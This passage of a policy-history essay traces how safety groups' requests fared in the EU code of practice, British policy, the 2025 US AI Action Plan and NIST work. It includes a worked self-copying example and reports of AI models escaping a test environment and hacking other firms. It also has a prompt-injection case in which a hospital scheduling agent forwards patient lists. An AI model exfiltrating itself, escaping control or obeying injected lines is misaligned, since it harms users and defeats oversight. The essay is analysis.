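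The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) reports in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the drafters' reason was that these risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", such as the EU's data protection and online platform rules. CDT replied that the other laws leave a gap. For example, an employer might buy a hiring tool, built on a general-purpose model, that marks down applicants who write in a regional dialect. The Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to the maker of the tool, but they do not clearly oblige the developer of the underlying model to test it for prejudice, even though the same flaw would reach every product built on it. CDT also cited research in which larger models understood a dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds generally, at least some bias gets worse with capability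 and would fit the EU's definition.

A joint letter from civil society groups, published by CDT (2025), pointed out that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a company had identified, so a company that left discrimination off its list would also avoid outside scrutiny of that risk.

Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, made nearly the opposite complaint in *EU AI Act*, its response to the third draft. It was concerned that the drafters had defined risks outside an established scientific consensus, and for that reason wanted developers to share their evaluations more openly.

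The drafters gave the rights groups part of what they wanted. The final chapter still requires developers to assess only four named risks every time. But when they look for others, they must draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, sexual images of children and concentration of power. The developer then decides which of these, if any, amount to systemic risks from its model. This is firmer than an optional list, but a company that doesn't want to identify further risks probably won't.

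### Tiers that can stop a release

Under the code, a company has to define measurable tiers of model capability for each of the four named risks, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that reaches the next one.

This example of loss of control uses invented numbers. A company tests whether its model can copy itself to an outside server and breaks the task into ten steps. Models that complete up to five steps are in tier 1. Those that complete six or more are in tier 2, which calls for isolated computers and constant monitoring. The new model completes four. The code requires a safety margin for such things as weak testing and improvements after the test, so the company adds two steps because better tools might help the model later. The total of six puts the model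 in tier 2, so the company cannot release it until it has installed the tier 2 safeguards.

Signatories promise to proceed with a model's development, release or use only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. NIST's AI RMF has a similar sentence on stopping work, but it is voluntary.

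Each company still writes its own tiers, so the one in the example could have put the boundary at nine steps and released the model. But it would have to explain to the AI Office why nine steps is safe, because signatories send the office an unredacted copy of their safety framework and a report on each model, with detailed reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. This is weaker than a government red line but a good deal stronger than NIST's approach, which doesn't require a company to show its reasoning to anyone. How much stronger depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff to read the reports critically and is willing to reject one.

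GovAI had also asked NIST, without success, for guidance on how companies should organize their risk management. The code requires companies to divide responsibility for oversight, ownership of each risk, support and monitoring, and assurance, which is essentially auditing. This closely matches GovAI's proposal, and Anderljung helped lead the group responsible for governance, but banks have long organized risk management in much the same way. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) gives companies a legal analysis of this commitment and a checklist for implementing it.

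### Outside evaluators and the companies' objections

Companies objected most strongly to external evaluation. Some told the drafters that the code should encourage it rather than require it. They noted that the Act lets developers choose internal or external testing, that few outsiders are qualified to test for systemic risks, and that there is no settled way to judge whether a test is valid. Thornton and colleagues at GovAI had conceded much of this in 2023 but still asked the US government for outside audits. Companies also objected that the draft covered products built on models as well as the models themselves, and asked for fewer overlapping commitments.

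The companies won several changes. The third draft dropped the key performance indicators that the AI Office could have used to measure compliance, and narrowed the requirement for outside evaluation, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* (2025). The drafters reduced the number of safety commitments from 16 to ten in the final version. CAIDP had counted 30 uses of "are encouraged" in the second draft and wanted firmer language.

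External evaluation remained the default, with two exemptions. A company may skip it if it cannot find qualified evaluators after a real search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. It may also skip external evaluation for a model that is about as safe as an existing "safe reference model", or safer.

The second exemption lets any model already on the market before the code appeared serve as a reference, unless there are reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. A company could therefore release a model in 2026 without outside testing by showing that it scores no higher than an early 2025 model that also had no outside testing. This weakness does limited harm, because the new model would have to be no more capable than the old one in the relevant ways, and the exemption leaves evaluators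 free for the models that need them most.

After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exemption for similarly safe models. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally not to delay publication of findings by more than 30 business days.

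### Who signed

In July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic committed to signing the code, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*, a web page by a participant in the drafting. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act.

xAI accepted the code's chapter on catastrophic risks and rejected those on transparency and copyright, which suggests that it did not object to safety testing. Meta is still bound by the Act despite refusing to sign the code. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler), written by a lawyer who represents model developers, says that the office expects companies either to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in some other way.

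### Enforcement in 2026

Developers had to comply from August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not punish them for another year. Since August 2, 2026, it can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €200 million could therefore owe up to €15 million, or 7.5 percent of its turnover.

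In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff at the time.

On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. These questions closely follow the code's commitments. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and risks a fine if it ignores that too.

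Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that by October the office was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had hacked other firms. Lawyers disputed whether the Act applied. It generally exempts testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI's models were in testing when they escaped. But the Act also requires developers of systemic-risk models to reduce risks that stem from a model's development. Both companies had also signed a code whose drafters wrote that its measures apply both before and after release. A company could still answer that the code is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If that argument succeeds, the EU's rules on loss of control will be weakest before release, when a developer knows least about a new model.

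In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, published by FLI, also reports a letter to EU leaders from the nonprofits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They were joined by Stuart Russell, whose Berkeley center had contributed to the 2021 filing to NIST. They wanted the Commission to be ready to take measures up to fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to be able to verify details such as computing power and test results.

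That is a fair description of the code. In the self-copying example, the AI Office would learn from the company that the model completed four steps. The office can run its own evaluation, but a few dozen people cannot evaluate every model. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

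In early December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal proceedings could begin that month.

| Request on the code | Who made it | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| A required list including CBRN and loss of control | Safety groups | Adopted |
| Testing by outside evaluators | Safety groups, CAIDP | Partly adopted: the default, with two exemptions |
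| Thresholds at which work must stop | Safety groups | Partly adopted: companies set them and justify them to the AI Office |
| Fundamental rights among the risks that every company must assess | CAIDP, CDT | Declined, though companies must consider them |
| Public risk assessments | CAIDP | Partly adopted: summaries, where needed to manage the risk |
| Outside evaluation encouraged, not required | Companies | Declined |
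| Fewer commitments | Companies | Adopted |

### The British white paper

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines, financial services and data protection, apply five principles to AI in their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision. It proposed no new regulator or law, though the government expected to later give regulators a legal duty to consider the principles if they needed one.

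This plan suits hospital software, which NIST's framework also handles well. A medicines regulator already understands the consequences of a missed heart attack, which a new AI agency would have to learn. The government also worried that a law written in 2023 would soon be out of date.

General-purpose models fit the plan badly. Suppose a company releases a model that people use for tax advice, medical questions and chemistry. The financial regulator can act against a bank that uses it carelessly, and the medicines regulator against a maker of diagnostic software, but neither is responsible for checking before release whether the model would help someone make a nerve agent. The government recognized this difficulty. It asked in the consultation whether measuring computing power could help govern foundation models, and it planned a central team to watch for risks that fell between regulators,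 including unlikely but extreme ones.

The consultation closed on June 21, 2023. Safety groups wanted binding rules for developers of frontier models. They argued that only the developer can test a model before others build on it, and that voluntary commitments put the companies that keep them at a disadvantage. Two weeks later, Anderljung and many co-authors made the fullest case for such rules in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They proposed safety standards, requirements to register with the government and report to it, and powers to enforce the standards, possibly through licenses. They acknowledged that licensing could entrench the largest companies.

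The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, pointed out in the consultation that no regulator has full responsibility for areas such as recruitment, so nobody would apply the principles there. It shared the safety groups' doubts about relying on existing regulators, but its main concern was people already affected by automated decisions.

UK ministers took the risks seriously but preferred voluntary measures to early regulation. Before hosting an international summit on AI safety in November 2023, they asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* lists misuse, loss of control and societal harms as the risks to manage, and describes publication as a way to make voluntary commitments transparent. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that the country should not rush to regulate something it did not yet understand.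 He set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and companies gave it access voluntarily.

### The February 2024 response and the frontier bill

The government answered the consultation on February 6, 2024, after receiving about 400 written responses. It kept the five principles and the existing regulators, gave the regulators £10 million to build their expertise, and asked several of them to publish their plans by the end of April.

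The UK government moved closer to the safety groups' position on frontier models in its response to the AI white paper consultation. It treated "highly capable general-purpose AI" as a separate category and sorted the risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, which it called "autonomy risks". It also accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate, once the risks were better understood.

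But the government would consider binding rules only if existing safeguards were no longer adequate, existing legal powers were insufficient, it had found targeted measures that would work, and it doubted that all companies would keep their voluntary promises. Each condition is reasonable alone, but together they make early action unlikely, because the best evidence that a voluntary promise has failed is often the accident it was meant to prevent. NTIA's plan to monitor open models had the same weakness.

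At a second summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would set thresholds for intolerable risk and would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Safety groups had wanted this kind of strict commitment in NIST's documents, but each company chooses its own thresholds and no authority can punish a breach.

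The Labour Party won the general election in July 2024 after promising binding regulation of "the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models. In that month's King's Speech, which set out its planned laws, the new government said only that it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation" for those developers, and did not list a bill. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November that legislation would follow in 2025. It would have made the companies' voluntary agreements legally binding and the AI Safety Institute independent. Such a bill would have been narrower than the EU's rules and quicker to write, because the companies had already agreed to the substance.

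The UK government did not introduce its planned AI bill in 2025. In February it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and, like the United States, declined to sign the declaration of the third AI summit, held in Paris. By June, British newspapers were reporting that ministers had delayed the bill by at least a year in favor of a broader one that would also cover copyright. The broader bill would be harder to pass because musicians, authors and publishers were already fighting the government over the use of their work to train AI. In December, more than 100 parliamentarians backed a call by the campaign group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. It is unclear how far the plan for a bill got in 2026.

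A separate bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative member of the House of Lords, would have created an AI authority. It passed the Lords in 2024 but fell when Parliament dissolved for the election, and he introduced it again in 2025. Bills from individual members rarely become law without the government's support.

| What safety groups wanted | Outcome in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|
| Frontier models treated as a separate category | Adopted in the February 2024 response |
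| Loss of control recognized as a risk | Adopted in the same response |
| Government testing of frontier models | Partly adopted: companies give access voluntarily |
| Thresholds at which work must stop | Partly adopted: 16 companies promised to set their own |
| Registration or licensing of developers | Declined |
| Binding rules for frontier developers | Declined in 2024, then promised by Labour, with no government bill by the end of 2025 |

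## The 2025 AI Action Plan and the revision of the NIST framework

On January 20, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, under which NIST had written the Generative AI Profile and its guidelines on misuse. The repeal did not affect the AI RMF, which is based on an act of Congress. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to sustain and enhance America's "global AI dominance" and told his advisers to write an AI Action Plan.

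The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025) opened a public consultation on February 6 on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that OSTP received 8,755 comments, more than 20 times as many as NIST had received on its drafts of the AI RMF.

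NIST can only write voluntary guidance, but a president can direct agencies, restrict exports and ask Congress for laws. Safety groups that had kept their requests within NIST's powers could now ask for more.

### Requests for a White House focused on dominance

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose Jason Van Beek to write its submission. He had spent 20 years as an adviser to John Thune, by then the Republican leader of the Senate. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) put loss of control first, as some of FLI's letters to NIST had, but described it as a danger to the president. Van Beek argued that a system that escapes its makers' control could undermine executive power just as a rival authority could.

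He asked for a moratorium on developing systems with the potential to escape human control, including those able to improve or copy themselves. The filing gives no test for "potential", so the moratorium might have covered very little, or nearly everything if a cautious official could find some potential in any capable model. In 2022 FLI had only suggested that NIST list self-improvement among unacceptable practices.

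FLI also wanted the government to require off-switches in all advanced AI systems. The switch would automatically halt a system that behaved dangerously, and only a person could turn it back on. But dangerous behavior is hard to recognize. If the detector wrongly flagged one request in a million, a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day would shut down 100 times a day, and its operator would soon make the detector less sensitive. For the most capable systems, FLI preferred a dead-man's switch, which stops a system unless someone keeps signaling that it may continue. This removes the false alarms, but the person sending the signal still has to notice that something is wrong, and the system must be unable to forge the signal.

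The filing revived FLI's earlier request for red lines, which NIST had declined to draw in 2022 and 2024. Van Beek proposed that NIST decide which models are too dangerous to share with adversaries, considering their usefulness for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that the government put those models under export controls, which are legally binding. He wanted no exception for open models, so developers could not publish the weights of a model that NIST judged too dangerous. Eight months earlier, NTIA had recommended against restricting open weights.

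ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025) went further still. It proposed an independent regulator run by a commission with members from both parties, and three kinds of license:

| License | Who would need it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers using more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model | Plans for managing risk, including how to shut the system down |
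| Compute | Data centers and cloud providers above 10¹⁷ operations per second | Tracking hardware and checking customers' identities |
| Application | Anyone building a product on a licensed model | Declaring its purpose and sector |

The two computing thresholds fit together loosely. A data center exactly at the compute threshold would reach the training threshold after

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds

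or a little over three years of continuous work. ControlAI would therefore have licensed many places too small to train a frontier model alone. There is a reason to do so, since 12 such centers working together without losses would need only about three months.

ControlAI also wanted to ban certain abilities regardless of model size, including surpassing people at general tasks, breaking out of an assigned environment, and improving other AI. Read literally, the last ban would stop an engineer from using a chatbot to fix a bug in training software.

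Other groups asked for less than they had before. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to license the most dangerous systems. The center's *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025) instead makes external national security audits its top priority, although it still warns that a total loss of control could kill millions of people. The Center for AI Safety had backed licenses in 2023, but its advocacy arm, CAIS AF, now asked for stronger reporting requirements for frontier developers. It took most of its other proposals from a strategy by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI.

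That strategy included deterrence, in which the United States would gather intelligence on foreign AI projects and build up offensive cyber capabilities so that a rival would expect sabotage if it pursued something destabilizing. This might slow a reckless project abroad, but other governments could apply the same reasoning to American companies, and an intelligence agency would have trouble telling a dangerous training run from an ordinary one. CAIS AF also suggested turning the AI Safety Institute toward enforcing export controls, which is an odd proposal from a safety group because the institute was the main US government body that tested models for dangerous abilities.

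METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, changed its language least. Its *Response to OSTP on AI Action Plan* (2025) warned that AI systems may plausibly acquire unintended goals, hide them and resist correction. It asked for formal standards on when and how developers should measure abilities that threaten the public directly, such as helping with weapons or hacking, and abilities that make every other danger worse, such as working alone for long periods, automating AI research, or getting around developers' controls. METR also wanted the government to prepare rules on reporting, outside oversight and security, and bring them in above certain thresholds if circumstances called for it.

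MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* kept its central claim that AI could end humanity, but argued that its recommendations made sense whatever one thought of that risk. The recommendations included maintaining American technological leadership and coordinating with China.

The new framing made a moratorium harder to defend, because if the goal is to stay ahead of China, the obvious objection is that China will not observe one. FLI's only response in its filing is to keep American models and chips out of foreign hands. The filing also uses the phrase "maintaining global dominance", a year after FLI had urged NIST to work with China on standards for military AI. MIRI and ControlAI did try to answer the objection. ControlAI suggested that Trump, as a dealmaker, negotiate an agreement in which China and others would accept American safety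 standards and help pay for them.

### What the developers wanted

Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, proposed a partnership with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". Companies that joined would receive classified information about threats, an easier route to government contracts, and protection from liability, including exemption from state laws on the security of frontier models. He acknowledged that only Congress could grant the exemption. He counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year and argued that they would hold back American companies while Chinese ones ignored them.

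Under this arrangement the government could test new models. But Fortune (2025) pointed out that most of the leading companies had already promised this voluntarily under Biden, so OpenAI was asking for a new concession in return for something the government largely had already. In 2023 Sam Altman had asked the Senate for a licensing agency.

Google also asked the federal government to override state rules on frontier AI. Mark Brakel, FLI's policy director, criticized the companies' lobbying in a talk shortly before the plan came out. In *The White House AI Action Plan*, he wanted them to lobby for the safety positions they took in public.

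Anthropic (2025) was closer to the safety groups. It asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute and have NIST work with the intelligence agencies to develop national security tests for powerful models. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become worryingly better at supporting parts of biological weapons work. It also wrote that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI posed them.

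That condition resembles METR's thresholds and NTIA's plan to monitor open models, and has the same gap. Anthropic expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields, as early as late 2026. A government that began collecting evidence in 2025 would have had perhaps two years to build a testing team, agree on what counts as critical, and pass a law.

### The plan, request by request

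The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the text in its entry *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Request | Who made it | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on AI that could escape control | FLI | Declined |
| Mandatory off-switches | FLI | Declined |
| Licenses for frontier developers | ControlAI | Declined |
| Mandatory outside audits | Center for AI Policy | Declined |
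| Government tests for weapons and hacking risks | Anthropic | Adopted, in partnership with developers |
| Standards for measuring dangerous abilities | METR | Partly adopted: weapons and hacking, but not autonomy or automated AI research |
| Reporting by frontier developers | CAIS AF, METR | Declined |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | FLI | Partly adopted: help with incident response, no duty to report |
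| Research on explaining how models work | Center for AI Policy | Adopted |
| Location checks on advanced chips | CAIS AF, FLI | Partly adopted: agencies should explore them |
| Intelligence on foreign AI projects | CAIS AF, Anthropic | Adopted |
| Coordination with China | MIRI, ControlAI | Declined |
| Whistleblower program | FLI | Declined |
| Tracking of AI's effect on jobs | FLI | Adopted |
| Federal override of state laws | OpenAI, Google | Partly adopted: less AI funding for states with burdensome rules |

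The administration accepted proposals that expanded the government's knowledge or capabilities, and rejected nearly all those that would have imposed duties on developers. The passage on frontier models was the most favorable to the safety groups. Although President Trump had repealed Biden's order, his plan treated the dangers of these models as a matter of defense. It said that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", naming cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and told a NIST unit to test for these risks together with the developers.

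The plan does not list loss of control among the risks to test for, but it does fund work on the problem for another reason. The White House observed that nobody can fully explain why a model produces a given output, which makes AI hard to use where lives are at stake, as in the armed forces. It therefore recommended a program, led by the Pentagon's research agency, on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), control systems and resistance to attack. Many of the same tools can help the military get dependable systems and help researchers study deceptive models. However, military needs may determine what gets funded, and a system can be very dependable in tests while pursuing a goal its makers would not want.

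The White House went further than NTIA, which had decided to wait and see on open-weight models. It left the decision to publish weights to developers and told agencies to encourage publication.

### Screening orders for genetic material

The plan's firmest provision on catastrophic risk applies to biology laboratories. Anyone who wants to build a virus from a digital genetic sequence generally has to order the DNA from a company or own a machine that makes it. Careful companies compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. The plan recommended that the government require every institution receiving federal research money to use only suppliers that do both, and that it enforce the rule rather than accept the institutions' word.

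This protects against a misused chatbot without regulating the chatbot, much as Princeton's technology policy center had advised NIST to defend the places where attacks arrive. But a terrorist with no federal grant is not bound by the rule and can look for a supplier with few university customers. Someone could also buy harmless-looking fragments from several companies and join them later. The White House anticipated something like this and called for suppliers to share data on suspicious customers. A harder case is a new pathogen that resembles nothing in the database, one of the two biological dangers that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had told NIST to put first.

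Several groups welcomed the plan. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, the legal scholar Charlie Bullock (2025) wrote that he was particularly excited about the section on frontier models, though he thought its value would depend on how agencies carried it out. Researchers at IAPS, a policy nonprofit, praised the plan's security proposals and listed next steps. Anthropic noted that many of the recommendations reflected its own filing, and said it still wanted strict export controls and transparency standards for developers. Nobody can say which filings influenced the plan, since there were 8,755 comments and Anthropic, METR and several nonprofits had made overlapping requests.

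### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Four filings in March had made different proposals for the institute. Anthropic wanted to preserve it, and Lehane wanted to "reimagine" it as the companies' single point of contact with the government. CAIS AF suggested that the government consider giving it export enforcement duties, and ControlAI wanted to make it a regulator with the power to order shutdowns.

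The outcome combined parts of what the two companies had asked for. CAISI kept its agreements with developers and its tests for cyber and weapons risks, and began dealing with industry on the government's behalf. Under the Action Plan, it was also to look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and publish assessments of whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

The unit lost the word "safety" from its name but probably became more important. More than a dozen of the plan's recommendations name CAISI, on subjects from data center security to incident response, but none gives it authority over companies. If CAISI found that a new model made novices much better at producing a nerve agent, it could tell the developer and the security agencies, but the developer could still release the model. The plan also could not give CAISI the permanent basis in law that ControlAI had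 requested, because only Congress can do that.

### The deletions

The White House told NIST to revise the AI RMF "to eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology pointed out that the AI RMF doesn't specifically mention misinformation. The framework does have a category on workforce diversity, equity and inclusion, and a subcategory on the environmental impact of training and running models. NIST could probably comply by cutting or rewording a few lines.

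The White House named only the framework itself, not the Generative AI Profile. About a third of the profile's actions deal with false or untraceable content, so if officials applied the instruction to the profile too, they would have to rewrite much of it. In doing so, they could reopen its treatment of weapons or of plans to halt development.

None of the three deletions concerns catastrophe, but they show a weakness in the Berkeley group's 2021 approach, which put catastrophe under one heading with disinformation and the energy use of large models. If NIST had adopted that category, the White House would have been ordering it four years later to remove the other two topics, and catastrophic risk might have been removed with them.

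### The consultations of 2026

In January 2026 CAISI asked for views on the security of AI agents, and much of the request was about attackers. For example, if a hospital's scheduling agent reads patients' emails, an attacker could send it a message with a hidden line telling it to forward the week's patient list. If the agent treats that line as an instruction, the attacker gets the list without breaking into anything.

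CAISI also asked about agents that harm security without being attacked, for example because they pursue the wrong objective. Safety groups had tried for years to get NIST's documents to cover this danger, and NIST had turned MIRI's 2024 proposal on it into a test for outside attackers. The request treated both this danger and outside attacks as security problems. OpenAI's models escaped six months later, an example of the danger MIRI had in mind.

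Riggs, Hamin and colleagues later wrote an overview of the responses to a CAISI request for information, very probably this one. It is unclear which established safety groups responded to it, or how many took part in the year's other consultations.

In April NIST published a concept note on AI in critical infrastructure. The AI RMF suits guidance for operators of power grids and waterworks, because an operator has a definite use to assess. Such guidance does less to address the correlated failures that FLI described to NIST in 2022. For example, 40 water utilities might use the same model to set chlorine doses. Each tests it on its own plant and finds one bad dose in 10,000 days, which all of them consider tolerable. If the failures are independent, some utility has a bad day about every 250 days, and the others can send help. If a faulty update causes them, all 40 fail on the same morning.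 Only the model's supplier or a regulator could foresee this, so guidance for operators has to tell them what to demand from suppliers.

The rest of the year's documents were mostly about measurement. In July, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST would grade models in selected areas using exclusive data. Private test questions matter because a model may have seen public ones in training. NIST released a draft on evaluation, NIST AI 200-2, in August and opened its draft on measuring uplift in November.

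Uplift tests need guidance because a badly designed one tends to make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task from 10 to 20 percent. A trial with 30 people per group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in five. To find one four times in five, a developer would need about 200 people per group. Without an agreed standard, a company can run the small trial, find no significant difference and publish the result in good faith.

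This partly meets METR's request for measurement standards, at least for weapons. It does not address METR's other request, which was to prepare requirements that would apply when a measurement gave a bad result. A company whose well-run trial shows a 10-point rise must still decide for itself whether that is too much.

On November 9 NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and the defenses against them, with comments open until December 18. The draft uses "SI" for all AI, as Trump ordered in September, so safety groups that want stricter treatment for the most capable systems now have to find another name for them. In 2025 ControlAI asked the White House to ban superintelligent AI, by which it meant systems that surpass people at general tasks. In NIST's current usage, a hospital's scheduling agent is also an "Agentic SI System".

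### The AI RMF in December 2026

In August 2026, 13 months after the White House ordered the deletions, NIST's website still listed the revision of the AI RMF as in progress. NIST had apparently not released a draft by early December. Practitioners were still using the 2023 text. For example, Saxton (2026), in *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, matched a set of company controls to its 72 subcategories and last checked the comparison on November 10.

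The framework's recommendation that organizations stop development when catastrophic risks are present therefore still stands, though the framework is voluntary. Whether it remains depends partly on how much NIST decides to change. If NIST makes only the changes the White House ordered, the recommendation should survive, since it doesn't concern misinformation, diversity or climate. It would also stay in Part 1, outside the list of outcomes.

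A full rewrite would put the sentence at greater risk but could also improve it. Officials who wanted a framework friendlier to industry could soften it, as NIST softened its misuse guidelines between drafts. But the administration has itself written that frontier models may soon help people make weapons. That is a good argument for moving the sentence into the list of outcomes, under risk tolerance, where the Berkeley group put it in its own profile. The wording could matter a great deal if Congress passes a bill like Ted Lieu's.
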